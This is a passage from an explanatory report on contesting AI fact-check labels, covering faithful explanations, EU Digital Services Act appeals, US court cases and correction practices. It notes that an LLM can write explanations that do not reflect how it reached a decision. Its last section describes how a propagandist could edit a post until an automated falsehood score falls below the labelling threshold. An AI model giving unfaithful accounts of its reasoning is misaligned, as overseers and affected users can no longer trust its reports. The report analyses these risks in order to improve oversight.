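The second study by He and colleagues suggests that people would partly sort themselves in this way. In it, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives chose the chatbot that used left-leaning outlets. In everyday use, convenience may matter more than politics, because someone reading a post on X can tag Grok without leaving the page.

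People can choose different correctors without becoming divided on the facts. In the second study, correct verdicts moved both liberals and conservatives in the right direction. But afterwards, conservatives trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press less than liberals did, although the two groups had not differed significantly on those headlines beforehand. In the first study, everyone used both chatbots, and no such gap appeared. The gap in the second study was small, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this is only weak evidence that choice can separate the groups.

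The chatbots also had fact-checking sites in common, which real competitors might not. A company competing for politically loyal customers has a reason to avoid telling them unwelcome facts. Competing on independently measured error rates would give it a reason to correct its mistakes, but users would need to see those rates before choosing a chatbot.

A platform could run a second model from another company on widely shared claims and have a person review any disagreements before it displays a verdict. This would provide some of the benefit of competition without relying on users to compare systems. Showing both verdicts would be cheaper, but it could create false balance if one model had found much better evidence than the other.

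## Explaining decisions and contesting them

Even two independent checkers sometimes agree on a wrong verdict, and anyone harmed by that verdict needs a way to change it. Contestability is the practical ability to learn the reason for a decision, challenge it and have it corrected.

Suppose Dana, an American living in Dublin, posts an accurate account of the discarded ballots in Santa Clara County, but a platform's software mistakes it for the Sonoma rumour and labels it false. To contest the label, Dana needs six things:

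- notice of the label, early enough for a challenge to matter
- the exact claim that the system judged
- the evidence it used, and any it found but rejected
- the reason the evidence led to the verdict
- a reviewer who can reverse the decision
- repair that reaches the people who saw the label

If one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. Without knowing which claim the system judged, Dana might send the registrar's statement that the Santa Clara ballots were real. A hurried reviewer could compare it with the Sonoma fact-check, see that officials there had found only old envelopes, and reject the appeal. If Dana knew that the software had matched the post to the Sonoma fact-check, Dana would only need to point out that the fact-check was about a different county.

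People other than authors also need explanations and a way to contest decisions. The Sonoma workers accused of hiding ballots would have to contest the *absence* of a label, and they would receive no notice because the platform had done nothing.

### Kinds of transparency

An operator can be open about its system in general and still tell Dana nothing useful about the label. It can also give a reason that did not affect the decision.

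| What the operator discloses | What Dana could learn | What Dana still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data or error rates | How the matching software works and how often it fails | Why it matched this post |
| An explanation of one decision | That officials found old envelopes and no ballots | Whether this was the real reason for the label |
| An explanation that reflects how the system decided | That the software treated the post as a copy of the Sonoma rumour | Whether anyone will act on the mistake |

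When a company publishes its code, as X has for its Community Writer, outsiders can look for faults that affect many people. In *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (2026), Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez describe calls for such openness about the data and models behind AI judgements. Published code helps researchers more than it helps Dana, who would have to run it on the same inputs to learn what happened to one post.

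An LLM can easily explain a single decision, but its explanation may not be faithful. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the system reached its decision. If asked to justify the label, the LLM could write a fluent paragraph about old envelopes even though the label came from a similarity score. An operator can test faithfulness by removing the evidence the explanation cites and running the system again. If the verdict stays the same, the cited evidence may not have mattered, although other documents could have been enough to support the verdict.

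Keeping records is more reliable than asking the model afterwards to explain its decision. The operator can save the search queries, the retrieved passages, the match with an earlier fact-check and the threshold for a label. Dana would have seen the mistake about the county in these records, although they do not reveal what happened inside the model.

### What fact-checkers want from automated tools

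For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents about what an automated fact-checking tool should explain. The interviews took place in June and July 2024 and lasted about an hour each. Participants described a recent claim they had checked, the tools they used at each step and what they needed to know about those tools. The researchers then coded the transcripts for recurring themes and found no new ones after the eighth interview.

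Nine of the ten raised replicability, meaning that a reader can repeat the check. Some avoided paid tools because readers could not use them. They wanted software to meet a similar standard by listing the sources it searched, the search terms it used and the passages that supported its verdict. One said a useful account would name the tool that searched someone's posts, the period it covered and the keywords it used to narrow the results. The same person had once received a 20-page academic paper explaining a tool, and found it no help.

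Confidence scores also left participants dissatisfied. One asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. Another wanted to know the reason for the doubt, for example that the key report came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. Dana could respond to a reason like that, but not to a score of 74 with no explanation.

Participants disagreed about whether an explanation must reflect how the software actually worked. Some would accept one that did not, as long as it was clear and they could show it to readers. Another worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Participants also said that their own articles present a straight path through research that was often chaotic, so human explanations are not entirely faithful either. But a fact-checker who leaves out a dead end still knows which evidence settled the matter, while an explanation that an LLM writes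 after its decision may not reflect what produced that decision.

The study is good evidence of the kinds of explanation professionals want, but not of how common each preference is, because it included only ten people, all interviewed in English. Fact-checkers' needs also differ from Dana's because they can ignore the output of a tool they distrust, but Dana cannot ignore a label that everyone else sees.

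Explanations can also do harm. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which two common kinds of explanation did not change how true people judged news stories to be, but made people rely more on the system when it was wrong. An operator should therefore test whether its explanations help people find errors, not only whether people like them.

### Where a Community Note and a chatbot reply leave Dana

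Suppose the mistake appears in a Community Note on X. Dana can read the note and open its links, and someone with the right skills could recalculate its score from X's public data. But the raters who approved the note don't have to answer Dana's objection. X lets post authors request additional review, but this invites more ratings, and no editor or judge within the programme can overrule the raters on the evidence.

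If enough raters change their minds, the note disappears. That protects later readers, but people who have already read the note have little reason to return to the post. X has sent notifications to people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later received a note. It could use the same list to tell them when a note was removed because it was wrong.

A reply from Grok gives Dana even less to work with. It looks like any other reply in the conversation and usually cites no source. Dana can tag Grok and explain the mistake, but the system that made the mistake also answers the challenge. Even if Grok accepts the correction, its new answer appears further down the conversation, while the original remains where most readers will see it. A chatbot that accepted every author's objection would also accept objections from authors whose posts are false.

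### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, applies to Dana's Facebook label. It protects users in the EU wherever the platform has its headquarters. The final text, published by the Council of the European Union (2022), provides for an explanation, then an internal complaint, then outside review.

Article 17 requires a service to give a statement of reasons when it restricts a post, payments, access to the service or an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must give the facts the service relied on, the rule it applied and how the user can appeal. Where relevant, it must also disclose that automated tools were used to find the content or make the decision. It must be specific enough for the user to appeal effectively. If the software confused two counties, "false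 information" would be a poor statement because Dana could not tell what to dispute. However, Article 17 does not expressly require the service to list evidence it rejected.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Supervision is a weaker guarantee than a fresh human judgement. An employee who approves hundreds of software recommendations an hour might count as supervising them but would be unlikely to notice that Dana's post concerned a different county.

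Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It charges the user little or nothing, and if the platform loses, the platform pays the body's fees. But the platform does not have to follow the decision. Dana can also go to court, but that would cost much more than contesting most labels is worth.

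The act covers much of what Dana needs, but it is weakest at repairing the harm from a mistaken label. A platform that accepts a complaint must reverse its decision without undue delay, but Article 20 does not require it to tell people who saw the label that the decision was reversed. If 40,000 people saw Dana's post with the label and 500 see it after the label is removed, the reversal reaches only those 500. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2025) told Meta's Oversight Board that, as far as it knew, Meta automatically notifies people who have shared a post containing false information. Meta could send those people a retraction in the same way.

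### Is a label a restriction?

All these rights apply only if the platform restricted Dana's post. Article 17 covers "any restrictions of the visibility" of content, including removal, disabling access and demotion (showing a post to fewer people), but does not mention labels.

In *Fair Moderation Process*, a chapter of a legal commentary on the act, Husovec (2024) argues that a label is not a visibility restriction unless the platform also restricts the content, for example by blurring an image. On this reading, the internal complaint process does not cover labels or added context either. Most companies seem to agree. Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database, and when Husovec looked, the only entries that treated labelling as a visibility restriction came from Facebook.

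The opposing argument is that a label can make a post ineffective without hiding it. Readers in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues believed true headlines less after a wrong verdict, and Dana may care little whether readers never see the post or see it and disbelieve it. But the article refers to visibility, and interpreting that to include every added line of context would create paperwork even for very small services. Husovec has some sympathy for scaling procedural rights to the severity of the measure, with fewer for labels than for closed accounts. A lighter duty could still require a platform to identify the claim and evidence behind a label and offer a human review.

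On Facebook, Dana has a stronger case because Meta, according to EFCSN, also demotes posts that fact-checkers rate false. Meta would find it hard to argue that a false post does not break its terms and that Article 17 therefore does not apply, because Article 14 requires platforms to state in their terms any restrictions they place on users' content.

Dana's right to appeal may therefore depend on a demotion that isn't visible on the post. If Meta replaced its European fact-checks with penalty-free notes, as it did in the United States, authors would avoid the demotion but lose their clearest legal ground for demanding an explanation.

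The European Media Freedom Act gives news organisations a further right. Since 8 August 2025, very large platforms have had to give qualifying media providers reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting their content under the platforms' own terms, according to an official answer published by the European Parliament. A newspaper that published Dana's story could therefore object before it was demoted, while Dana could object only afterwards. Hearing objections first prevents some errors, but it also lets a false story spread for another day.

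### How appeals turned out in 2025 and 2026

People who use these procedures often win. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026) reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users had appealed internally. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so this is not the error rate for all moderation. The figure also combines many kinds of decision, so it does not show how often appeals against fact-check labels succeed.

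Outside review handles far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two other services. It issued 10,285 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default without judging the case. Most of these disputes concerned suspended accounts. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review.

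Its results on misinformation were different. When users complained that a platform had left misinformation online, the centre overturned the platform's decision in only 96 of 310 cases (31%). Judging by totals elsewhere in the report, it also seems to have upheld all 12 misinformation removals it reviewed. The headline figure of 59% would therefore be a poor guide to Dana's chances.

The centre began accepting disputes about warning screens and demotions only in March 2026, so these results provide almost no evidence about such disputes. A complaint that concerns only a label could fail before anyone considers the evidence. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026) explains that a body may reject a case because it lacks competence in the subject or because it finds no dispute that Article 21 covers.

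Outside bodies can press platforms to explain their fact-checking. Gript, an Irish news site, reported that a body called User Rights criticised TikTok for leaving up a video about climate change whose claims fact-checkers had found inaccurate. User Rights said that TikTok had neither described its fact-checking in enough detail nor adequately justified its decision.

A user who wins an appeal may still get no remedy. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that by August 2025 Meta had carried out about half of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions in cases where it responded. The centre later made more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three civil-society groups about hateful posts, and according to its report it knew of only a handful that platforms had implemented. Its decisions took an average of 65 days, so if Dana had posted in the week before an election, even a successful appeal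 would have come long after the vote.

### Labels and AI statements in US courts

Someone who posts from California has no equivalent right to a statement of reasons or an outside review. Their usual legal route is a defamation suit, which requires a false statement of fact, not just an unfair opinion.

The television journalist John Stossel sued Meta after Facebook labelled one of his climate change videos, on forest fires, as missing context and another as partly false. He complained that the page linked from the first label wrongly attributed to the video the claim that poor management, and not climate change, caused the fires. In *Stossel v. Meta Platforms* (2022), a federal court in California dismissed the case and treated the labels as protected opinion.

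The ruling protects fact-checkers from having to defend every disputed judgement in court. Whether a video lacks context depends partly on what a viewer needs to know, and people can reasonably disagree about that. But a good appeal procedure would work well for complaints like Stossel's about the attributed claim. A reviewer could compare the video with the claim under review and correct any mismatch without ruling on defamation.

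In a label, the claim that a post's author invented a quotation would be easier to disprove than "missing context". US law also tends to protect opinions more strongly when the speaker discloses the facts behind them. An automated label with no explanation could therefore be more open to a defamation claim than one that links to the evidence, though *Stossel* did not concern an AI-written fact-check.

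Court cases about AI-written statements have so far given little help to people in Dana's position. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. The only person who received the answer was a journalist who had seen warnings about errors and did not believe it. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, and found no proof of fault or harm.

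A public reply from Grok would be different because it can reach thousands of readers, many of whom did not ask the question or see any warning, and because it responds to a request to check whether something is true. It is also less clear that Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users write, covers text from a company's own model. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, but the two sides settled, so no court ruled on these questions in that case.

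### One human error and 215 appeals

Correcting one person's post may leave the cause of the error in place. A case from Colombia shows how, although it concerned removal rather than fact-checking.

In September 2020 a Facebook user posted a cartoon that altered the crest of Colombia's national police to show officers beating someone with batons. Meta's software automatically removed the post 16 months later because the cartoon was in a bank of prohibited images. A human reviewer had wrongly added it. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, 215 people appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of them won. Meta still kept the image in the bank until the case reached the board, which ruled against the removal in September 2022.

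Reviewers had therefore found the same mistake about 211 times without anyone correcting its source. Each successful appeal restored one post, while the software continued to remove others. People who did not appeal did not get their posts back, even though Meta had ample evidence that those posts were also harmless.

The same could happen to Dana's label. If an appeal removes it without changing the match to the Sonoma rumour, the next person to mention the Santa Clara ballots will get the same label. The fact-checker may be unable to help, because its verdict on Sonoma was right and the platform's software made the mistake.

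An operator could re-examine a match automatically after a few successful appeals. If reviewers mistakenly reverse 10% of correct labels and their errors are independent, three appeals in a row against a correct match would all succeed only 0.1% of the time. Three successes in a row would therefore be a good reason to suspend the match and check every post it had affected. The Oversight Board similarly recommended that Meta reassess images whose removals users often appealed successfully.

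### How fact-checkers correct their own mistakes

Professional fact-checkers are the obvious standard for comparison, though their practice is uneven. The code of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) requires members to correct known errors in the original article. If an error is substantial, the correction note must give the accurate information and explain what happened. Members must also keep a public record of corrections and give people a way to request a correction.

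Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John (2026), in *Beyond compliance*, examined the websites of 62 member organisations. Of these, 61 had a published policy and 58 had a way to request a correction. Between January 2024 and mid-October 2025, 42 of the organisations published 490 corrections in total, and 19 published none. The researchers took a random sample of 299 corrections and recorded what each one changed and explained.

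Most corrections were minor. Of the 299 in the sample, 171 updated facts without changing the conclusion, 64 fixed spelling or style, and 56 changed the verdict or its methodological basis. If the sample is representative, the 62 organisations published only about 92 corrections of the last kind in more than 21 months. Because the study covered only published corrections, it is unclear whether serious errors were rare or organisations seldom acknowledged them.

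About two-thirds of the corrections did not identify who was responsible for the error, and more than a third did not explain its cause. A similar share appeared within 24 hours of the original article, but about a quarter took a week or longer. Brautović and colleagues relied on automatic translation for many of the websites, which may have affected some of the coding.

Automated correctors could do better on several of these points at low cost. Software can record when each verdict changed, what new evidence caused the change and which posts carried the old verdict. It can also send the new verdict to everyone it notified of the old one. Human review costs more, and some of the funding for it is shrinking. EFCSN's *Recurrent and prominent systemic risks in the EU* (2026) reports that Meta cut its payments to fact-checkers by about 25% for 2026. EFCSN represents organisations that receive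 this money, so it has an interest in opposing the cut. Still, organisations with less money will probably have less time to review disputed ratings.

### Does disclosure help manipulators?

An operator may object that everything it tells Dana also helps people who spread falsehoods on purpose. Suppose a system labels any post that scores above 0.90 for falsehood and shows authors their scores. A propagandist whose post scores 0.93 could change a few words, see the score fall to 0.91, and keep editing until the post passed. Without the score, the propagandist would learn only whether each attempt had failed. Showing scores would make the repeated submissions described by Yajima and colleagues much more efficient.

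Publishing a list of the sources that a system trusts could also help someone place misleading pages where the system will find them. Some evidence has to stay private for other reasons, such as protecting a whistleblower's identity. Yajima and colleagues list privacy violations among the risks of automated fact-checking, but they also list misunderstandings that can arise when a system does not explain its results. Secrecy can also hide manipulation inside the company, such as the instruction for Grok to ignore certain sources.

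The objection applies strongly to publishing live scores and exact thresholds, but much less to explaining individual labels. Dana doesn't need the threshold or the model's weights to correct the confusion between two counties, only the claim, the evidence and the reason for the label. An operator could give those three things to every author, let independent auditors inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and limit how often one account can resubmit nearly identical text.

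The DSA makes some allowance for abuse. Platforms do not have to give a statement of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam. After a warning, they must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones. Husovec notes that the spam exception would not usually cover war propaganda, because that is not commercial. A propagandist with hundreds of accounts could still collect explanations and infer some of the system's rules. Operators can slow this down by withholding details from accounts when they have good evidence of coordination, provided that a person can review that finding too.
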